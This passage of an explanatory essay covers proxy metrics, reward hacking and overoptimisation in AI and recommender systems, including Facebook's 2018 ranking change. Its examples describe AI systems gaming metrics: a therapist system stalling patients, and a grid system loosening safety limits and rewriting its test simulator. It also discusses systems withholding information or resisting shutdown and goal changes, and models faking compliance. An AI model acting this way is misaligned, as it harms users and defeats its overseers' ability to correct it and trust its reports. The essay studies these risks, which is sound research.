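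Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a definition that better captures realistic cases. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), they start from a metric that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, and call it hackable if maximising it gives a worse result than the reference policy did. This is close to Neth's comparison with the status quo. It also matches what users would complain about, since they would mind a new feed that was worse than the old one far more than a metric that misranked a theoretical policy.

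### Rewarding a step toward the goal

A small error can also do great damage if it falls in the wrong place. People often value something because of what it leads to, and a system that learns from their choices may treat the step as the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this with an example that has three states:

- An ordinary state, worth 0, which the system can leave only with a small probability at each attempt.
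- A preparatory step, worth −1, where the system can stay for as long as it likes.
- The goal, worth a large amount M, after which the system returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% per attempt. A system that always tries to move on spends most of its time waiting but earns about 0.97 per period on average. Suppose also that the metric is correct except that it values the preparatory step at 5 instead of −1. By this metric, moving on earns about 1.03 per period, while staying at the step forever earns 5 per period. A system that maximises the metric will therefore stay, and its true value will be −1 per period, the worst possible result.

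The usual way of training reward models can introduce this error because it assumes that raters judge only what each option is worth in itself, when they may also be judging where it will lead. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters do this while comparing single steps, a reward model with enough data learns the anticipated value of each state instead of its actual value. In an earlier experiment that they cite, a system trained this way to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

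They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward each short success. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist could earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely.

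The proof that a slight error of this kind leads to the worst outcome covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the problem will arise more widely where the system can reach the goal only rarely and can return freely to a step that looks promising but is worth little. Help that ends a person's need for help fits both conditions well. They acknowledge that a provider who saw a therapist system stalling could correct it, but the system might then stall at a different step.

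### Why competence makes a bad metric dangerous

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make it safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The system in their model understands its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

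They measure a metric's quality by its mutual information with the true objective, which is roughly how many bits of information the metric carries about what the designer wants. A designer who teaches the system through ratings must supply at least about that many bits of data.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or the objective. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is an uninformed reward function, an arbitrary objective that a highly capable system pursues with full knowledge of its environment. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the settings they consider, the second result is much worse than the first. A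 catastrophe is any performance below a chosen threshold between the two.

Under their assumptions, a metric that keeps expected performance at or above the threshold T must satisfy

bits in the metric ≥ D / a

D = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)).

Here q is the average result of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D reflects how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome, and it is larger when q is closer to zero. The other quantity, a, is the probability that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. Dividing by a matters because most outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to specify many safe ones as alternatives.

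With invented values of T = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the metric needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large company could supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers, using the example of an AI system that maintains a company's software. An outcome there is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The theorem therefore shows what the danger depends on, but whether the requirement is too large to meet depends on quantities that Marklund and colleagues illustrate but do not measure.

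Their example of an electricity grid shows why the danger comes from competence. A coding system that does nothing leaves the grid as it was, and one that acts at random is unlikely to write code that anyone would accept. But suppose a very capable system is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing tests on a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid that trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

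The most doubtful assumption is that learning whether one outcome is good doesn't help the system judge any other. Human values are more regular, since someone who minds one blackout will mind the next. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and *a* becomes the probability of reaching a group. They argue that this probability may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. A critic can reply that a competent operator can nearly always reach some outcome in which the lights stay on, even though almost every particular history of the grid is out of reach. If so, *a* is close to 1 for that group and most of the requirement disappears.

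### What critics can deny

Critics can accept these proofs but deny that they describe real companies, which do not pursue one metric forever. YouTube, for example, replaced clicks with watch time and later added survey ratings. The theorems about final outcomes assume that the system finishes maximising before anyone intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss revising the objective as a remedy, as does the 2026 catastrophe paper. The catastrophe paper also leaves open whether its result applies to systems that companies train and then freeze before deployment, as they do with most chatbots.

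The theorists can answer that revision works only if someone notices the harm in time. Neth points out that the effects of pursuing a metric may be delayed, and that people may miss them or attribute them to unrelated events. Facebook took two years to see that a feed with fewer quality adjustments had reduced activity. Any new metric will also leave something out, so the same pressure starts again after each revision.

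The premise that attributes compete for resources is also open to challenge. The proof of Theorem 1 requires that cutting something unmeasured frees resources for something measured. At Wayfair, however, personalised rankings raised purchases and shortened people's searches, so both the retailer and its customers gained. Cross and colleagues accept that in some worlds one state is best for every attribute and no incomplete metric can do harm, though they regard those worlds as unnatural. The theorists reply that once a company has made every improvement that benefits everyone, it can raise its metric further only at the expense of something else. How soon it reaches that point depends on the metric. Increasing the time people spend in a feed leaves them less time for sleep and friends, whereas increasing the number of factual questions answered correctly takes much less from users.

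The assumption that the system optimises almost completely is the easiest to dispute. In the table, utility peaks when the service has made about two-thirds of the possible gain in its metric, and it falls below the starting point only after about 99% of that gain. A company that stopped between those points would have left people better off than before, though not as well off as it could have. Neth concedes that the results concern the long run and do not show how quickly harm arrives.

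Strong optimisation also does not always end in harm when a metric's flaw is random error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme true values. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation goes from helpful to useless to harmful, in some cases without limit. The claim that any incomplete metric fails is therefore too strong as a general law, although it holds under the conditions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out.

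But the 99% figure comes from only one example, and from the most favourable route through it. In the example with exponential utility, a system that starts at x = −1 has made people worse off as soon as it passes x = 1, and there is no maximum for it to approach. Partial failures also matter. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), language models that exploit their metrics rarely collapse completely, but learn to look good to the evaluator without doing what the developers wanted.

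Better search can also change a system's behaviour abruptly, so a good record under weak optimisation is limited evidence about strong optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel when researchers improved its training, and so far exceeded its earlier performance that it broke the simulator. A feed whose metric rises by a fraction of a percent with each release may be far from that metric's maximum. A system that can rewrite the tests that measure it could reach the maximum much faster, and its developers would get no warning from its score.

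## The case for limited optimisation and goals that people revise

The theorems about incomplete metrics describe systems that optimise a fixed metric as far as possible. A developer can stop sooner or change the metric during optimisation. Several of the theorists recommend one or both, because optimising an imperfect metric is often worthwhile up to a point.

### When an imperfect metric still helps

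A simple model treats the metric as the true objective plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the score, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A company then picks the highest-scoring of several options. On average, it gets:

| Number of options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
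|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of each winning score is luck. But the true value keeps rising as the company considers more options, and it is always about 71% of what the company would have got by measuring the goal perfectly. The company can do better by averaging several metrics whose errors are independent. With four such metrics, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a true value of about 2.9.

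Real errors are rarely independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and the two together covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is then close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This rises with m whenever the goal varies more than the error does. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the result "benign" Goodhart because the correlation between score and goal still falls towards zero within the top-scoring group. Options just above a high threshold have nearly equal scores, so the small differences between them carry little information about the goal. A company that finds its metric no longer predicts quality among its top-scoring videos therefore can't conclude that it has optimised too far.

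Optimising the score can also cause harm when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, if the error varies more than the goal. With goal variance a = 1, error variance b = 4 and covariance c = −1.5, each extra point of score comes with an average loss of a quarter of a point of true value. But the score and the goal would then be negatively correlated in ordinary data too, so a company could discover the problem before it started optimising.

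### Errors with heavy tails

That early warning disappears when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the goal is distributed as before, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Among ten options, the largest error is typically about 4, so the goal still influences which option wins. Among a million, the largest error is typically about 1,200, while the largest true value is about 5. The option with the largest error therefore almost always wins, and on average it is no better than one picked at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which the expected value of the goal stays below some limit however high the score gets.

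In the strong form, further optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum. They construct an example in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. A feed would resemble this if the longest viewing times came from the videos that did viewers least good. Among options scoring above m, the average true value falls roughly as

(η/m)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is now a number that is larger when extreme errors are rarer. At b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the true value to a quarter. At b = 4 it cuts it to an eighth, so the lighter tail does more damage. In this construction, the rarer extreme errors are, the lower the goal must be to produce one.

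*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance which case applies, because working out how the error behaves would require a formula for the goal, and a developer who had that formula would not need a proxy. The paper treats the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow in any respect that the metric leaves out, and concludes that developers need to limit optimisation. Not knowing how the error behaves also makes it hard to decide where to set that limit. In practice, developers would need an occasional check on the true objective that played no part in training.

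### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true objective rose and then fell during optimisation. Having people rate every reply would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised chatbots against those smaller models, and checked how the large model scored the chatbots' replies.

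They measured how far each chatbot had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two systems give every reply with the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the large model's scores:

picking the best of n replies: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

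The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In each formula, α determines the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, were generally more robust.

When a system picks the best of n replies, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when n is about 150. It is still 0.95 at 1,000 replies and returns to its starting point only at about 24 million. Going somewhat past the peak therefore does little harm with this method, because each further step requires many times more replies. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

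These curves are now mainly of historical interest. They show smaller models diverging from a large one, which had its own errors, some of which the smaller models probably learned. The constants were also fitted to chatbots much weaker than today's. The fall after the peak does rule out the simplest model of these systems, in which the metric equals the goal plus an independent bell-curve error, because the true score would then have kept rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi's later results suggest that no single curve will fit every metric.

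### Staying close to a trusted model

One common way to hold back is to penalise a system for drifting from a model that its developers already trust. For a chatbot, this is usually an earlier version of the same model. Training then maximises

λ × (expected score) − (KL divergence from the trusted model).

The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. The best solution multiplies each behaviour's probability under the trusted model by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A behaviour with zero probability under the trusted model stays at zero.

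In an invented example, a trusted model chooses equally often among 1,000 behaviours. Of these, 499 are worth 0.4 and score 0, and 500 are worth 0.6 and score 1. The last one exploits a loophole, so it scores 3 but is worth −1.

| Pressure (λ) | Average score | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
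| 5 | 2.96 | 97.8% | −0.96 |

Mild pressure mostly shifts the system from mediocre behaviours to good ones. Strong pressure finds the loophole.

Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem concerns unrestrained systems, but they also prove that some intermediate level of optimisation is safe. Their baseline is the set of policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They assume there is some chance that a few of these policies are better than the rest. Under that assumption, however little information the designer can convey, there is a metric within that limit that leads the system to beat the baseline when optimised at the right level of pressure. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level or how large the gain will be, and it could be tiny.

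A drift penalty can also fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when errors have heavy tails, some policy always achieves an enormous score and a small penalty while doing little for the true objective. Suppose the trusted model gives a certain reply once in a million times, and the metric mistakenly scores it at a million. If training makes that reply a thousand times more common, the average score rises from about 1 to about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The system has learned almost nothing except how to trigger the error. A metric with a ceiling, such as a five-star rating, is much less vulnerable to this problem.

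The simplest alternative is early stopping, which ends training before the score peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a drift penalty helped about as much as stopping early. The penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given distance from the starting point, but the large model's score did not measurably improve.

### Limits on extreme choices and side effects

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives up on finding the best option. It ranks the things a trusted source might do by their score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, taking the trusted source's own probabilities into account. With q at 1%, no behaviour can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. So for any harm, including one that nobody has thought of,

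expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted source) / q.

If the trusted source causes some disaster once in a million choices, the quantiliser causes it at most once in 10,000.

In the bell-curve model, a quantiliser choosing from the top 1% of options gets an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for picking the best of 1,000. The quantiliser's average is about a fifth lower, but it can make a bad option at most 100 times as likely, whereas picking the best of 1,000 can make it up to 1,000 times as likely.

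However, the bound is only as good as the trusted source, and it weakens quickly over a series of choices. If a disaster requires ten choices that each look harmless, and the system quantilises each one separately, the multiplier could reach 100 to the tenth power. A quantiliser also cannot discover a plan that the trusted source would never have tried, though people often want a more capable system to find such plans.

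Impact penalties leave the system free to search but discourage it from changing things its metric omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the ideal case, in which every omitted attribute stays unchanged. If the metric also values the measured attributes correctly, any gain in the metric is a gain for people.

Holding some attributes fixed is safe, but it can prevent any improvement. In the recommendation service example, the starting feed has 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, which uses the whole budget. With diversity and well-being fixed, the system cannot improve the feed. Utility stays at 16, although a small sacrifice of diversity could have helped to raise it to 20.

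A real system would also have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. One proposal penalises any difference from the world as it would have been if the system had never existed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, object that avoiding impact is sometimes wrong. Their example is a robot moving boxes across a room with a vase in the way. Normally the robot should go round the vase, but if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase unless those people regard it as sacred.

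Economists have long recommended weaker incentives for people whose jobs involve several different tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom on teachers, who may serve their pupils better on a fixed salary than on pay tied to test scores. They also describe a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages the mechanics to recommend unnecessary repairs. Similarly, a self-driving car's designers would reward speed less than they could, so that courtesy to other drivers, which is measured much less reliably, still affects how the car drives. Sometimes it is best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the metric entirely.

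### Changing the metric along the way

Limited optimisation reduces the damage from a bad metric, while revision is meant to replace the metric before the damage occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that people inspect the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the metric, replace it or switch the system off.

Without further assumptions about an AI system, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a minute gain in its score. Small gains in the metric are real gains under two assumptions. The first is that the system is efficient, meaning that it cuts an unmeasured attribute only to free resources for a measured one. The second is that the metric covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as people do. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility people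 get from spending slightly more of the budget on it.

In the recommendation service, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, utility peaks at 20, and the guarantee no longer holds, so people should stop the system at that point.

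Revising goals depends on people checking the results in time. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by 1 a week. Utility peaks after four weeks and returns to its starting level after six. With a monthly review, people would catch the peak, but with a quarterly review they would find diversity and well-being at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require that the system not change the world too quickly for people to react.

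Combining revision with an impact limit also provably leads to the best possible outcome. At each review, the new metric covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the system must leave the rest unchanged. In the example, the system would first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then trade well-being for engagement quality until those were also 5, bringing the service to its maximum in two steps.

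However, the reviewers must know how sensitive every attribute is, even well-being. This is less demanding than measuring well-being for every post, since a company can afford a careful study every few months. But someone still has to do the study, and the proof assumes that its results are correct.

Marklund and colleagues also see promise in goals that a system keeps learning about as it works. The designer could comment on what the system does, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings. They do not determine when this would prevent a catastrophe.

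### The stated metric as evidence

A system could also treat its metric as a clue to what its designers wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. The system assumes that designers choose a metric because it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and reasons backwards:

P(true goal | stated metric) ∝ P(stated metric | true goal, design setting) × P(true goal).

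The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

The designer of the box-moving robot gave it one point per box and tested it in a room with no vases. The robot considers two possible goals. Either only boxes matter, or boxes matter and a broken vase loses 10 points. Both goals call for the same behaviour in the test room, so the designer would have written the same metric either way, and the metric is no evidence about whether vases matter. If the robot initially gave the two goals equal probability, it still does when a vase appears. Knocking the vase over would save time worth half a point but lose 5 points in expectation, so the robot goes round it.

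The test room had no vase in it, so the designer's failure to mention vases isn't a sign that they don't matter. A ranking system could apply the same logic to watch time. Its designers chose that metric when video makers were still competing for clicks, so the choice is weak evidence about the value of videos that people later made to maximise watch time.

The method protects only against mistakes that the system can anticipate. A robot that did not account for the possibility that vases matter would still break one. A very cautious robot has the opposite problem. It could end up asking about every chair, because almost any new object might matter.

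### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a metric to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what an employee should do and be paid in every circumstance. Nobody writes such contracts, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot enforce a term that depends on something it cannot verify. Metrics are incomplete for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it did not foresee that the boat would circle the same targets and never finish the race.

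Sometimes it is better to leave gaps in a contract. Two companies that expect to know more next year may sign a simple contract now and plan to renegotiate it, or rely on a court to settle whatever they left out. A developer can likewise release a system with a rough metric and plan to revise it, though this means accepting the risk of harm in the meantime.

The comparison also explains why incomplete contracts work as well as they do. A person paid to carry boxes will walk round a vase that the contract never mentioned, because they know that they might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed if they broke it. Lawyers would say that the contract has implied terms, which come from law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need something similar. They consider programming in one community's values as impossible as writing a complete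 contract, so the system would need to be able to work out what the relevant community expects.

Human employees have their own interests, whereas an AI system's goal is chosen by its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this difference shrinks once training begins, because the system then pursues its stated goal, which may conflict with what its designers want. A sufficiently strategic system might withhold information from people about to rewrite its goal.

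### Written principles in place of one number

Some developers now put the implied terms in writing. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

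OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should also follow relevant social norms by default. Users can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but to prevent sycophancy, its default is not to adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

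OpenAI describes two opposite mistakes in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" helps least in cases its users did not foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email that they might regret, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction that they will reconsider as their decision. This is close to the informed-preference view of welfare, except that the user has to do the reflecting.

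Mowshowitz considers the document solid but thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. He observes that few people would reject any of the five values, but that the values often conflict. He also regrets that OpenAI lets users override the control of side effects.

A sceptic will object that a model must be trained to follow a document. If training rewards replies that a grader judges to comply, the grader's verdict is a proxy metric like any other, and the model may learn to look compliant. In one OpenAI evaluation of compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s. Earlier generations scored lower, which OpenAI attributed partly to changes in the Spec since it trained them. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and says it is exploring new training methods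 to teach the values behind it.

The objection is right that written principles do not escape Goodhart's law, but they provide a standard outside the score. A sycophantic reply that earns a thumbs-up counts as a success under a metric built on those ratings, but anyone can compare the reply with the Spec and judge it a failure. Principles are also easier to revise than a learned reward model, because people can read them and argue about a sentence. And a capable model can apply them in a situation that no grader ever scored, much as the worker relies on custom in the case of the vase. Whether it will do so reliably is an empirical question. A compliance score is better evidence of this if the company keeps it out of training and does not use it to choose which version to release.

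### The price of restraint

Each form of restraint limits what AI can achieve, and the loss is largest where AI might do the most good. For example, a system that stays close to familiar behaviour is unlikely to find a cure for cancer.

Anyone who judges by the metric will also undervalue restraint. In the loophole example, the company that stops at λ = 1 serves its users best, but a competitor at λ = 5 reports a score almost four times as high. If investors and customers see only the score, the careful company will be under commercial pressure to raise its own λ. Users may eventually notice the difference, but the competitor could have taken much of the market by then.

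Revision can also come too late. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a capable system under strong optimisation would learn to resist correction, because being switched off or modified would lower its score. If so, developers could not count on fixing the metric later and would need to limit optimisation from the start. That conclusion depends on the system acting as a strategic agent, and the paper cites controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown or keep their existing goals. With most recommendation systems, revision can come too late even without such strategic behaviour. Facebook took two years to see that removing quality adjustments had reduced activity, and companies change their ranking systems far more often than every two years.

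A company in this position can slow its system to the pace of its reviews, which again reduces performance. Or it can review more often, but then it has to rely on quick measurements such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings, which caused the original problem.

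## The case for measuring welfare more directly

Some researchers think companies could avoid much of this trouble by measuring something better than clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, argues for this in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders include Facebook and Google. Stray argues that companies already optimise on an enormous scale, and that this affects people even if companies ignore the effects. Stray also thinks the problem is easier for today's feeds than for a future superintelligent machine, because engineers can watch what a feed does and change its target.

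Stray's method begins with a measure of well-being, such as a survey question about life satisfaction. Ranking systems can't estimate how one video affects someone's life satisfaction, so the team also needs a proxy that can be estimated for each item. Managers judge the team by that proxy, engineers may write it into the ranking formula, and the company keeps checking that the proxy still tracks well-being.

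### Asking a sample and predicting the rest

Several platforms already use survey answers as the proxy. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works on Facebook's short-video feed. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well a video matched the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for differences in who was asked and who replied, then converts each one to a yes or a no. A small model learns to predict those answers, mostly from the main ranking system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour, and can estimate an answer for every user and every video. The ranking system gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low ones.

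Meta had previously inferred people's interests from rules of thumb about their behaviour. When those rules classed a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Because these ratings came from users, they are evidence that the ranking had not simply learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

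Few people answer such surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, or at most one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, data on clicks and watch time would outweigh so few answers. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters and add a training step that pulls the main model's rankings towards the answers.

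A small sample can still represent a platform's users well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can show surveys to a random selection of users, which avoids engagement data's tilt towards heavy users. The greater danger is that the people who reply differ from those who don't. If 80% of viewers are satisfied but dissatisfied viewers are twice as likely to answer, only 67% of the answers will be "satisfied". Companies can correct for differences they can see by giving more weight to answers from age groups or countries that seldom reply. They can't correct for a difference in satisfaction this way, because they don't know how the viewers who didn't reply felt.

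Survey answers are also proxies, and they depend on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues say that "worth your time" is a low bar and does little to separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube once tried to get more varied answers by offering "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also look for wording that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

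Companies may also choose survey questions by how well the answers predict return visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions at Meta. Without survey data, their model correctly predicted 78% of the time whether a user would come back the next day. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference. Adding answers about how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the figure to 83%, so the researchers built their ranking signal on that question. In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not establish that users benefit in the longer run.

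Asking users whether they will return predicts retention better than asking whether a video was worth their time, but it may be a worse way to measure welfare. If answers about whether a video was worth the time don't predict the next day's visits, they may reflect something that visits miss. A company that keeps only the questions that predict retention will end up paying for surveys that measure engagement.

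Another objection to asking people what they want is that they describe the person they would like to be. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. It isn't obvious which response reflects what they really want, since the like may have been an impulse and the request a passing resolution. Asking about a video that someone has just watched reduces the problem, because they are judging an experience instead of making a plan. Giving people what they ask for and seeing whether they stick with it would also help. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers' Facebook feeds would respond to their feedback over several months.

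### Asking about life as a whole

A question about one video cannot show whether a service is good for someone, but psychologists have standard questionnaires for broader judgements. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements about their lives, which comes close to asking them whether their considered preferences are being met. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, absorption in activities, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so it is closer to an objective list of goods. The simplest option is one question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Stray's Partnership on AI post reports that passing moods have little effect on the answers.

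That stability also makes these scales hard to use. Changes to a feed's ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If answers on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be a tenth of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group, or about 157,000 if the effect is 0.01 standard deviations.

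A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If a change harms one user in ten by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations. A company would therefore need to measure welfare separately for groups it has reason to worry about, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

Well-being scales are better suited to occasional checks on a whole product than to ranking individual posts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being a major open problem for these systems, because designers must define it, measure it in a working product and optimise for results that take months or years to appear.

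### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook tried to improve well-being through its feed. The company had reviewed research suggesting that passive scrolling could make people feel worse, while interacting with friends could make them feel better. That January, Mark Zuckerberg made "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) the new goal for product teams. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable. He also told investors that the company had surveyed thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen and designed its systems to match their answers.

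The company had another motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which drew on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The new scoring system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

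In tests that August, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" did well, drawing 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Facebook's own researchers found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

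Facebook staff proposed removing a ranking boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. The company removed it for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI (meaningful social interactions) as a means to well-being and was now protecting it for its own sake. In August 2021, it announced wider tests of a change that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

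In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a company spokesperson replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed, and that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. The point about history is fair, but it does not address the staff's finding that the formula rewarded outrage.

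In 2018 Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their well-being, comparing users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being, although the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could probably have detected an average difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations. The new ranking therefore probably had little effect on the average user's well-being. But the comparison could not measure the harm from publishers and parties posting angrier material, because both groups could see it.

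Facebook's main failure, by the standard of Stray's method, came at the last step. It had evidence that its proxy was not improving well-being and that users disliked some of the results, but it kept the proxy as its target.

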